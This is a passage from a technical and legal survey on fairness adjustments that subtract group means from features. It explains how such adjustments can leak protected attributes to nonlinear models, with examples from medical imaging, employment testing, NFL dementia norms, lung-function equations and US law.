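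This is consistent with Kilbertus and colleagues' Theorem 2, which allows any function of an adjusted feature if the effect is additive. The effect here isn't additive, because an additive effect would move every applicant's value by the same 0.2, and a yes/no feature can't move by 0.2. Johndrow and Lum's randomized adjustment avoids the problem because the adjusted feature still takes only the two original values.

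### Different shapes and joint patterns

Continuous features can also reveal the group after subtraction if their distributions differ in shape between groups. The college's adjusted test scores average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. Guessing group 0 for scores more than 6.8 points from zero, and group 1 for the rest, is right 66% of the time. The best guess from the raw scores was right 77% of the time, so subtraction removed some of the information about group but left a good deal of it.

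For some distributions, subtracting the group means makes group membership easier to predict. Suppose half of group 0 has values close to 0 and half has values close to 10, while everyone in group 1 has a value close to 10. The best guess of someone's group from the raw feature is right 75% of the time. The group means are 5 and 10, so after subtraction group 0 has values near −5 and +5, and group 1 has values near 0. Two cutoffs now separate the groups completely.

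Features that reveal nothing one at a time may still do so in combination. Let X and Y be two independent features (Y isn't the outcome here), each symmetric around zero, and let the group be

Z = sign(XY).

Suppose people whose X and Y have the same sign belong to the group Z = +1, and people whose signs differ belong to Z = −1. Suppose also that either feature alone gives no information about Z, though the two together determine it. Mean subtraction leaves both features unchanged because they average zero in each group. Quantile repair also leaves them unchanged because each feature has the same distribution in both groups. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives another example, with three variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 and pairwise independent but not jointly independent.

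Some nonlinear models also miss this pattern. A decision tree usually chooses each cutoff by how much it immediately improves the prediction, and a first cutoff on X or Y alone doesn't improve it. *Models under which random forests perform badly; consequences for applications* (2019) starts from a yes/no version of the example, often attributed to the mathematician S. N. Bernstein, to construct data on which forests of such trees predict poorly. A neural network may find the pattern more easily because it adjusts the weights on all features at once.

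Two attributes can combine in the same way. In the earlier example, residuals averaged zero for each sex and each ethnic group but not for their combinations. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem as "fairness gerrymandering" in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*.

### Removing the outcome from its own predictors

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, studied leakage in real data from a routine step in medical research, where analysts regress each feature on an unwanted variable, such as age, and keep the residuals. With a yes/no variable, this is the same as subtracting group means. They fitted the regressions on the training data and applied them unchanged to the test data, so a careless train/test split can't explain their results.

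One study used ten public benchmark datasets, five with a yes/no outcome and five with a numerical one, and adjusted the features to remove the influence of the outcome itself. Successful adjustment would have made the features worse at predicting the outcome. But on a dataset for predicting whether a bank's customers will sign up for a term deposit, a decision tree with at most two levels of cutoffs reached an AUC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the adjusted ones. The adjusted features were almost the same as the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99, but the tree used differences too small for a person to notice.

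An adjustment can improve performance by leaking information about the outcome, or by removing a nuisance that hid a real relationship. To tell the two apart, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature's values among the customers before adjusting them. Shuffled features contain no information about who signed up. The tree's AUC was 0.48 without the adjustment and 0.99 with it, so that information must have come from the subtraction.

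Removing the outcome from the features improved the predictions of single decision trees on eight of the ten datasets, random forests and neural networks on seven each, and support vector machines with curved boundaries on five. Linear models got worse, as expected. Hamdan and colleagues found no leak through linear models in any of their tests, though they don't rule one out.

The outcome is an extreme choice of variable to remove, because the model is trying to predict it and even a small leak improves accuracy. A protected attribute usually has a weaker relationship with the outcome, and leaking it can improve predictions only as far as it helps to predict the outcome. A repeat of the test therefore used simulated variables whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. On five of the ten datasets, a random forest still improved after the adjustment with at least one of these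 variables, and stronger correlations led to more leakage.

The design isn't extreme, though, as a test of whether the attribute can still be recovered. An auditor who tries to predict ethnicity from features adjusted for ethnicity is running the same experiment, with ethnicity as the outcome. An AUC of 0.98 would then mean that the adjusted features identify almost everyone's group.

Simulations and smaller examples show where the leaks come from:

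- *Yes/no features.* Two yes/no features from a heart disease dataset gave a tree with 117 nodes an AUC of 0.74. After the adjustment, a tree with only five nodes reached 0.99. In a simulation, a yes/no feature that was perfectly balanced between the classes leaked nothing, but swapping just two of its values in each part of the data raised the AUC after adjustment to 1.00.
- *Rounding.* A normally distributed feature with no relation to the outcome leaked nothing. Rounded to the first digit, the same feature explained 70% of the variance in the outcome after the adjustment.
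- *Skewed features.* One hundred skewed features that had nothing to do with the outcome explained 23% of its variance after the adjustment, while 100 normally distributed ones explained none. The leak grew with the number of features.
- *Two peaks.* In a simulated example, the adjustment moved one group's values between the two peaks of the other's. The share of variance explained in the outcome rose from 29% to 42%, although the feature was related to the outcome only through the variable being removed.

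Most tables about people contain features like these. Ages come in whole years, questionnaires have a few possible answers, and incomes are skewed.

### Leaks in two studies of speech

Hamdan and colleagues also examined a realistic medical case, using 6,016 features of speech recordings from 126 people, half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.71. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score from the features raised the AUC to 0.86.

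Most of the improvement probably came from the depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with having ADHD. Adjusting the speech features for that score alone raised the AUC to 0.91, and even with shuffled speech features the AUC was 0.84. So the adjustment meant to keep depression out of the diagnosis let the model diagnose ADHD from depression. Rounding can't be the cause here, because all the speech features were continuous. Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leak to skewed or otherwise non-normal distributions.

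In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) suspected the same problem in their own research. They recorded 231 healthy people speaking and computed 264 features of rhythm, pitch and loudness. After adjusting the features for sex, age and education, they tried to predict 66 measures of cognitive performance with random forests. The predictions were poor or useless for 64 of the measures. The other two were times on the Trail Making Test, in which people connect numbered or lettered circles in order, and the model explained 26% and 21% of their variance.

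Kuhles and colleagues write that they could have explained this apparent discovery by noting that speech and the test both depend on attention and working memory, and on some of the same brain regions. But the predictions got worse when they left sex, age and education in the features. They had expected better predictions, since all three are related to test performance.

They then shuffled the speech features 1,000 times and repeated the procedure on each shuffled dataset. For the easier part of the test, 20% of the shuffled datasets gave predictions at least as good as the real one, so the apparent success could arise without any information from speech. For the harder part, the figure was 1.7%, which suggests that speech contributed something. The evidence for a leak is weaker than in the ADHD data, because the results with and without the adjustment were fairly similar. Still, a researcher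 with a plausible theory and a standard procedure could easily have published a finding that was mostly about age and education.

### Chest X-rays and race

Medical images contain information about patients that doctors can't see. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove age, sex and race from embeddings of chest X-rays. They regressed each embedding dimension (more than 1,000 in every model they used) on the three attributes and kept the residuals.

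On one dataset, the AUC for predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. The AUCs for three racial categories fell from 0.85–0.87 to 0.46–0.51, which is about chance. The embeddings remained useful for diagnosis. The average AUC over 14 findings changed by between −1.4% and +1.8%, depending on the dataset and the image model. Weber and colleagues concluded that it was no longer feasible to predict the protected attributes.

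But they tested only linear predictors. Features whose averages are equal across groups are linearly guarded, so these predictors would have failed however much information about race remained. They also recomputed the regression on the test patients instead of using stored coefficients, which made the test averages equal too. For a single new patient, this calculation would turn the whole embedding into zeros. They list the linear-only evaluation as a limitation and leave a nonlinear extension to future work.

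Nonlinear predictors can do far better than linear ones on linearly guarded data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used LEACE to erase a concept from a language model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear predictor of the concept then had an AUC of 0.47, while a neural network had an AUC of 0.96. The same paper found only a little information in single scores that nonlinear models could still use, and removing it lowered the AUC by at most 0.021. He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After erasure, linear predictors had average AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, while neural networks had 0.86 to 0.90.

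### How subtraction revealed a chest tube

He and colleagues then applied Weber and colleagues' method to the collapsed-lung data, 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, to see whether it hid the chest tube. They gave a neural network the adjusted embeddings and the diagnosis, and measured how well it could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The table shows its AUC for embeddings from three image models:

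| Image model | Raw embeddings | After mean subtraction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.771 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.723 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.731 |

Subtraction made the tube easier to detect with all three models, by 0.066 to 0.142. A simplified embedding shows why. Suppose one of its dimensions is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Before subtraction, this dimension has the same value for all patients with the same diagnosis, so it can't be used to tell which of them have a tube. After subtraction, a patient with a collapsed lung has a value of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 with a tube and 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 without one, so the value now depends on the tube.

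It can do this because it uses each patient's tube status as an input. LEACE computes its output from the embedding alone, so the output can't contain information about the tube that wasn't already in the embedding. Other methods that need the attribute for new people can also add information about it, while the rest can only remove or rearrange what is already there.

### Equal averages within each diagnosis

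LEACE still left an AUC of more than 0.7, and part of the reason is the conflict between equal averages overall and equal averages within each outcome. He and colleagues also calculate how large the differences within each outcome must be. Take any linear score. Let m₁ and m₀ be its averages among patients without a collapsed lung, with and without a tube, and suppose a collapsed lung raises the score by d in both groups. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares with a collapsed lung, the overall averages are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Setting these equal gives

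m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

With shares of 88% and 11%, the score must be lower for patients with a tube by 77% of the distance between the two diagnoses.

The conflict remains even if we match whole distributions. Let h₁ and h₀ be the shares of patients with and without a collapsed lung whose score exceeds some cutoff, and suppose these shares don't depend on whether the patient has a tube. The overall share above the cutoff is then h₀ + π₁(h₁ − h₀) with a tube and h₀ + π₀(h₁ − h₀) without one. If the rates of collapsed lung, π₁ and π₀, differ, these overall shares can be equal at every cutoff only if h₁ = h₀ at every cutoff, which means the score is unrelated to the diagnosis.

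Even when the outcome and the attribute are unrelated, making a feature fully independent of the attribute may not be enough. He and colleagues give a yes/no version of the sign example, in which a feature records whether a patient has exactly one of the diagnosis and the tube. If each is present in half of the patients, independently of the other, nothing about the tube can be inferred from the feature alone, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work it out.

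The forced gap makes diagnosis worse for some patients. A linear model using the raw embeddings had an AUC of 0.95 when distinguishing collapsed lungs treated with a tube from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. After LEACE, the AUC fell to 0.61. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

TC-LEACE, the alternative that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, works as follows:

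1. Calculate the covariance between the embeddings and the tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung.
2. Rescale the embeddings as in LEACE and find the directions of these two covariances.
3. Remove both directions from every embedding.

The hospital needs to know the diagnosis and the tube status of the patients used for fitting, but neither for new patients. The table shows AUCs for RAD-DINO. In the last row, the attacker is whichever of a linear model and a neural network did better on validation data:

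| | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear model | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, better model | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE removed 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for linear diagnosis. A hospital whose recipients use neural networks gains little by switching from LEACE to TC-LEACE, because neural network diagnosis lost only 0.021 under LEACE. Neither method comes close to hiding the tube from a neural network.

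The guarantee also depends on having enough patients in every combination. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, a small sample for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. In that part of the data, a linear model detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. In the celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE clearly beat LEACE only where the two attributes were strongly associated, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of variables.

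When two groups of borrowers repay a lender at different rates, the conflict means reliable borrowers from one group can get lower scores than equally reliable borrowers from the other, even though both groups have the same average score.

### Checking adjusted features for leaks

The most direct check is to predict the attribute from the adjusted features and from the raw features, using held-out data. The predictors should include more than one kind of nonlinear model, since trees easily exploit rounding but may miss patterns like sign(XY). If the AUC is higher with the adjusted features, the adjustment has made the attribute easier to predict, which defeats its purpose. An AUC near 0.5 is encouraging but not conclusive, because a larger sample or a better model might still predict the attribute.

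The direction of the prediction matters, because a model that predicts the adjusted features from the attribute by minimizing squared error cannot detect any remaining dependence, however flexible it is. Its best prediction is the conditional mean, which the subtraction has made the same for every group. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* makes this point about a training method that relies on such predictions, using a variable whose mean is constant but whose spread depends on another variable.

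The auditor should repeat the check within each outcome. He and colleagues show how two common audits can miss a leak. After LEACE, a linear predictor fitted and tested on the same X-rays had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as it must. A nonlinear attack without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 from guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone. Within each diagnosis, the AUC was 0.77, so the embeddings did disclose extra information about the tube, although both audits suggested otherwise. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* also reports nonlinear tests and tests within each class. On short biographies, most erasure methods met the linear criterion overall but still left a person's gender easy to predict within each profession.

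Distance covariance is a single statistic that can supplement these predictors. It compares how far apart pairs of people are in one set of variables with how far apart they are in another, and it is zero only if the two sets are independent. Lee and colleagues use it as a penalty when training a model. On the COMPAS data, the penalty greatly reduced the differences between groups, and accuracy fell from 66% to 63–65%. Tests still rejected independence, with p-values close to zero. With enough data, these tests detect even small differences, so an auditor also needs to measure how large the differences are.

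Comparing how well the model predicts the outcome with and without the adjustment takes little extra work. A small drop in accuracy after the adjustment is normal. An improvement needs an explanation, though the explanation may be harmless. In the earlier example, where heavier policing inflated arrest records, the subtraction recovered people's actual conduct, which predicts the outcome better than the records do.

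Shuffling helps to decide between these explanations. For the lender, the procedure would be:

1. Shuffle each feature's values among the applicants, but leave everyone's group and repayment record in place.
2. Compute the group averages from the shuffled training data and subtract them.
3. Fit the model and test it on held-out applicants.

Any performance better than chance comes from the subtraction. The check is more sensitive when the model predicts the group instead of repayment, because a leaked group label may improve repayment predictions only a little.

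Shuffling across all applicants also erases the differences in shape between the groups, so it misses leaks that depend on those differences. In Hamdan and colleagues' simulation with two peaks, the model explained none of the variance when they shuffled the feature across everyone, but the rise from 29% to 42% reappeared when they shuffled it within each group. They recommend the shuffling test but know of no procedure that can rule out a leak.

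If the checks find one, the lender can fit a linear model to the adjusted features, which still guarantees equal averages. To keep a nonlinear model, the lender could train it on the original features and subtract the group means from its output, as Johnson and colleagues did with the random forest for wine ratings. Both approaches equalize only the averages.

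## Group differences that should be kept, and the law on group adjustment

Subtracting a group's whole average treats the entire difference between groups as illegitimate. Often part of that difference is real and relevant to the decision, and removing that part can do more harm than the bias the modeller wanted to fix.

Suppose a health insurer offers extra nursing care to its sickest members and estimates their need from past medical bills. True need averages 10 points in group A = 0 and 14 in group A = 1. Members of group A = 1 see doctors less often than their health warrants, so their bills understate their need by 1 point. The recorded averages are therefore 10 and 13.

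The right correction adds 1 to the record of everyone in the group A = 1. Subtracting the group means instead gives both groups an average of zero, so they look equally needy. A member of the group A = 1 with a true need of 14 then gets an adjusted value of 0 and ranks below someone from the other group with a need of 12, who gets +2. The biased record ranked these two people correctly, at 13 and 12.

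To see the effect on whole groups, suppose that the groups are equally large, that need is normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 3, and that there are just enough places for everyone with a true need of at least 15:

| Ranking by | Group A = 0 getting a place | Group A = 1 getting a place |
|---|---|---|
| True need | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Biased record | 7.8% | 33.9% |
| Record minus group mean | 20.9% | 20.9% |

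The bias in the bills costs the needier group 3 percentage points, and the subtraction costs it 16.

### Why the records can't separate bias from need

The gap in the records is the real difference plus the recording bias, here 4 − 1 = 3. The insurer would see the same records if need differed by 3 and the bills were accurate, or if both groups were equally needy and the bills overstated need in group A = 1 by 3. Subtracting the group means is right only if the groups are equally needy, which the insurer cannot determine from any amount of data on X and A.

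Data on outcomes may not be enough to decide which group differences to keep, either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two invented worlds that produce identical data on the attribute A, two features X₁ and X₂, and the outcome Y. In one world, A influences X₁, and X₁ alone influences the outcome. In the other, A influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences X₂, and X₁ is the sum of A and X₂. X₁ is the best prediction of the outcome in both worlds. This prediction is fine in the first world if we accept group differences in X₁, but in the second it is X₂ plus a bonus for group membership.

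To find the size of the bias, the insurer needs another measurement that doesn't have the same bias. For example, nurses could examine a random sample of members from each group. If they found average needs of 10 and 14, the insurer would know to add 1.

### Employment tests

Comparing people with the norm for their own group is an old practice, and who gains from it depends on what a low score leads to. Subtracting the group mean helps the group with the lower average when a low score keeps people from getting a job, but hurts that group when a low score entitles them to compensation.

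State employment offices in the US used the General Aptitude Test Battery to choose which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than others, and the US Employment Service feared that this would deter employers from using the test. The Service therefore converted raw scores into percentiles within three groups (Gottfredson, 1994, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. The offices referred people in order of percentile and didn't tell employers which group an applicant belonged to.

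This is a form of quantile repair. In the simplest case, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, it adds the gap between the group means to every minority score, which has the same effect as subtracting each group's mean from its members' scores. The Justice Department threatened to sue over the practice, and a committee of the Academies reviewed it.

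The committee found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a typical correlation of 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. It then compared ways of ranking applicants, using a more cautious correlation of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups. The table shows what would happen if the offices referred 20% of majority applicants:

| Ranking by | Minority applicants referred | Correlation of scores with performance |
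|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentile within group | 20% | 0.20 |
| Performance-based score | 19% | 0.20 |

The performance-based score is the committee's own variant. It aims to give equally good workers the same average score, whatever their group. Let r be the correlation between test and performance, measure both in standard deviations, and suppose that one regression line predicts performance in both groups. A gap of m on the test then goes with a gap of rm in performance. Predicting test scores from performance also has a slope of r, so the difference in performance accounts for r · rm = r²m of the gap on the test. The committee's correction adds the rest:

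m − r²m = (1 − r²)m.

For r = 0.3, the correction is 91% of the gap, nearly the same as adding all of m. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the correction would be zero.

The committee illustrated the case for an adjustment with a study of 91 White and 45 Black carpenters, and Gottfredson later simulated the effect of adjusting the Black carpenters' scores:

| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
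|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Poor workers among those who pass | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

On the raw scores, a good Black carpenter was much less likely to pass than a good White one. The committee thought it unfair that the errors of a weak test should fall mostly on a group already burdened by discrimination. The adjustment fixes this, but more than half of the Black carpenters who then pass are poor workers. An employer who cares how well the people who pass perform will look at the last row, where the raw scores already favored Black carpenters.

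Gottfredson also objects that the correction goes only to Black and Hispanic applicants, although the test's errors affect low scorers of every race. Another of Gottfredson's objections is that the offices referred people in order of score, highest first, so the correction mostly helped the higher scorers in those groups, who were not the ones the test had wrongly rejected. Finally, Gottfredson argues that the committee underestimated how well the test predicts performance, which would make its correction too large. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the formula would add 75% of the gap.

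Neither correction preserves the gap in job performance. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, gives a typical test gap between Black and White applicants of 1 standard deviation and a performance gap of 0.3 to 0.4. In 1971, the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed a fairness standard under which groups should be selected in proportion to their rates of success on the job. A correction following this standard would leave a score gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.09 under the committee's formula. All of this assumes that supervisors rate people fairly, and the committee warned that they may not.

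### Dementia claims in the NFL settlement

The National Football League (NFL) agreed to pay about $1 billion to retired players with brain injuries from concussions. To qualify for a dementia award, a player had to score poorly enough on cognitive tests. The scoring used race norms, which assumed that Black people start from a lower cognitive level (Claims Journal, 2022). A Black player therefore needed a lower score than a White player to show the same decline.

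Such norms typically compare a person's score with the average for healthy people of the same race, age, sex and education:

(score − group average) / standard deviation within the group.

The group average is used to estimate how well a player would have scored before the injury, which nobody measured. Suppose healthy people average 50 on a test, healthy Black people average 45, and the settlement pays anyone who scores at least 15 points below the norm. A Black player whose score would have fallen from 50 to 33 has lost 17 points, but he is only 12 points below the race norm, so he gets nothing. Using the general norm leads to the opposite error for a player who has gone from 40 to 34. He has lost 6 points but is 16 below the norm, so he is paid.

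The practice became public after two former players sued, and the parties agreed in 2021 to end it. By then about 2,000 men had applied for dementia awards and 30% had succeeded, according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*. In some cases the league had appealed awards to Black players because the doctor had not applied the racial adjustment.

MPR News' *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports the first results of rescoring the tests without race-based norms. Of 646 Black men, 61 now counted as having early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 others had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. So the norms had hidden a qualifying impairment in almost half of the men.

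Group norms have a better justification in the clinic. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* notes that someone who performs at an average level for their background can look abnormal next to a national average, and may get a false diagnosis. *Comparison of Urban versus Industry Normative Values of Immediate Post-Concussion Assessment* also found that urban high school athletes scored below the published norms for their age. It warns that students from poor areas may have to wait to return to school or sport even after they have recovered from a concussion.

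These arguments support using a good estimate of each person's earlier ability, but race is a crude way to estimate it. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* traces race norms to the assumption that race can stand in for social and economic conditions that affect test scores. A doctor can ask about schooling and occupation directly, and a test taken before the injury would be even better.

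### Lung function

Doctors compare the amount of air a patient can blow out with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, height and sex:

percent predicted = 100 × measured value / reference value.

For a long time the reference value also depended on race. *Global lung function initiative 2012 reference values for spirometry in Asian Americans* tested an older method that multiplied the White reference value by 0.88 for Asian Americans. Like subtracting a group mean, this compares people with their own group, but it uses division. A patient who blows out 3 liters against a reference of 4 liters is at 75%. Multiplying the reference by 0.88 gives 3.52 liters and raises the result to 85%. With a cutoff of 80%, the correction changes the patient's classification from impaired to healthy.

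In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended that doctors replace race-specific lung function equations with GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that GLI Global is a weighted average of the older equations for different races. It averages out the attribute, race, so group differences in lung function remain visible.

Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated what the change would do in the United States. According to Institute for Public Accuracy's *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function*, it may reclassify the lung function of 12.5 million people. The table combines figures from Managed Healthcare Executive's *How switching to race-neutral lung function equations would affect disease classification* (2024) and the medical reference service epocrates:

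| Effect of the race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of nonobstructive impairment | +2.34 million (+141%) | −5.3 million (−69%) |
| People excluded from firefighting jobs | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | +$1.1 billion | −$524 million |

Black people gain recognition of disease and compensation for it, but lose access to some jobs. So whether the old equations were unfair to them can't depend only on who benefits from a particular decision.

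A better test is whether race-specific equations predict illness and death more accurately than race-neutral ones. They should if a group's lower average lung function is harmless, because two patients of different races at the same percentage of their own group's norm should then face similar risks. But Physician's Weekly's *Researchers Compare Race-Based, Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations* (2024) reports that both kinds of equation predicted symptoms, new disease and deaths about equally well. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* adds that low lung function has similar implications for mortality in patients of different races, and that the race-specific equations may understate lung disease in Black patients.

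The best argument for some adjustment is biological. According to the pediatric review, genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but race is a poor substitute for ancestry, and pollution and other exposures also affect which values look normal. An equation that subtracts the effect of pollution along with that of ancestry classifies damaged lungs as healthy.

### Subtracting only part of a difference

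Kilbertus and colleagues offer a way to keep part of a group difference. They call a variable *resolving* if the attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will find no discrimination against women in these figures.

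Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men and 20% of women apply to the first, the overall admission rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. Subtracting the group means would treat this entire 24-point gap as bias, even though there is no gap within either department.

A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if the attribute influences it along some path that doesn't run through a resolving variable. This is the criterion for the "skeptic" viewpoint. To remove such influence in a linear model, let D be the resolving variable and let

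D := αA + N_D

X := γA + βD + N_X

R := λ_D D + λ_X X + λ_A A.

Now imagine giving everyone a value of D drawn at random from its usual distribution, which cuts the path from A through D. Substituting the equation for X into the one for R gives

R = (λ_D + λ_X β)D + (λ_X γ + λ_A)A + λ_X N_X.

The remaining influence of A disappears if λ_A = −λ_X γ, so the permitted scores have the form

R = λ_D D + λ_X (X − γA).

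In practice, the modeller regresses X on A and D together and subtracts only the part of the fitted value that comes from A. Johnson and colleagues correct suspect variables in the same way.

This solves the insurer's problem if the real difference in need comes from something on file. Let D be the number of chronic conditions, averaging 1 in the group A = 0 and 3 in the group A = 1, and let recorded need be

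X := 8 + 2D − A + N.

The group averages are 10 and 13, as before. A regression on A and D gives a coefficient of −1 for A. Subtracting the A term leaves X + A, which has group averages of 10 and 14.

The result is only as accurate as the resolving variable. Suppose doctors also underdiagnose the group A = 1, so that its members' records list half a condition too few. The equation in terms of the recorded number D′ is then X = 8 + 2D′ + N. The coefficient of A is zero, so the insurer concludes that the bills are accurate, although they still understate the group's need by 1. The opposite error occurs if a legitimate cause of need, such as age, is missing from the data. The coefficient of A then includes its effect, and the insurer removes a real difference as if it were bias.

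People can also disagree about which variables are resolving, and regression cannot settle that disagreement. If Berkeley had discouraged women from applying to the less competitive departments, for example, department choice would itself be partly a result of discrimination.

Partial subtraction, like full subtraction, requires knowing each new person's group. If the score can't use A, the condition becomes λ_X γ = 0, and the insurer would have to ignore the bills and use only the number of conditions.

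### Employment and credit law in the United States

The main legal obstacle to both kinds of subtraction is that they use each person's group. A cutoff on an adjusted feature is equivalent to a separate cutoff on the original feature for each group. In the lending example, approving everyone with adjusted savings of at least zero means requiring applicants to have at least the average savings of their ethnic group, which were 9,600 euros for group A = 0 and 4,400 euros for group A = 1.

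US law forbids adjusting employment test scores by group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added this ban to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Under the text that Mondaq quotes, employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to hiring and promotion, and it has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group. It covers mean subtraction, the within-group percentiles of the 1980s and the committee's smaller correction.

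According to Gottfredson, staff at the federal agency that enforces Title VII had begun pressing large companies to adjust test scores by race, and the idea had entered the record of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, agreed to ban the practice.

Lenders face a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists race, sex, age, national origin, marital status and receipt of public assistance among the characteristics the act protects. Yang and Dobbie note that Regulation B, which implements the act, bars race, sex and marital status from credit-scoring systems. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, conclude that different credit-score cutoffs for different races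 would violate the act, even if they equalized opportunity among people who would repay. The same reasoning applies to savings adjusted for ethnicity.

Subtracting a postcode average is easier to defend because the lender doesn't use anyone's ethnicity. Under disparate impact law, lenders can still be liable for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a test in which such a practice must serve a legitimate business need that the lender can't meet in a less harmful way.

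Fagan gives the example of a bank whose model relies on changes of last name and the number of joint accounts. Both lose all their predictive power once the model includes marital status, so they worked only as proxies for divorce. Fagan proposes that if two models predict equally well, the law should prefer the one that relies less on proxies. Correcting the postcode effect could help a lender under this rule, provided it reduces accuracy only slightly.

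Federal enforcement against disparate impact has since weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. Neither step would permit a lender to adjust scores by race, because that is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently based on a protected characteristic.

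### Using race to fit a model but not to apply it

Government bodies must also obey the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. Yang and Dobbie argue that their two procedures for pretrial release shouldn't trigger strict scrutiny. Both use race when fitting the model, but not when computing a defendant's score.

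They also point out that courts don't treat every use of race as suspect, and have allowed the police to use it in descriptions of suspects and the census to ask about it. In their view, a rule that forbids using race to fit a model defeats its own purpose, because the other inputs then capture part of the effect of race.

This argument applies to methods that use race only to estimate a correction, such as a public lender's correction for living in South. It does not apply to mean subtraction, because that method needs the race of every new person.

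Other legal scholars doubt that the distinction between fitting and prediction matters so much legally. Yang and Dobbie quote critics Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who say that such a process "explicitly discriminates" in order to prevent the effects of discrimination. Kim (2022) points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a malicious designer could use race during fitting to find proxies for an unwanted group and then exclude its members without using race in a prediction, which would clearly be illegal.

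Kim also thinks some uses of race at prediction time should be lawful. Stable housing, for example, might be a weaker predictor of reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones. A model that uses a defendant's race can take this into account and be more accurate for both groups. But Kim expects courts to object to mechanical uses of race that aim at a numerical target. Mean subtraction looks like such a case, because it makes the group averages equal whatever the reason they differ.

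In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which made race-conscious decisions harder to defend. As Fagan explains, the majority reasoned that because places are limited, giving one applicant an advantage because of race disadvantages another. The same is true of adjusted scores whenever they are used to fill a limited number of places.

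Critics can also use the ruling against Yang and Dobbie. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and a government that chooses a model because it will release more Black defendants could seem to be breaking that rule. Yang and Dobbie's reasoning suggests the reply that the model removes an influence of race and gives nobody a bonus.

If the model fitted without race is the neutral starting point, then correcting it takes something away from White defendants. Kim denies that there is a neutral starting point, because designers choose among many models that predict about equally well and nobody is entitled to the results of a particular one. The 2023 case was about admissions and didn't decide this question for predictive models.

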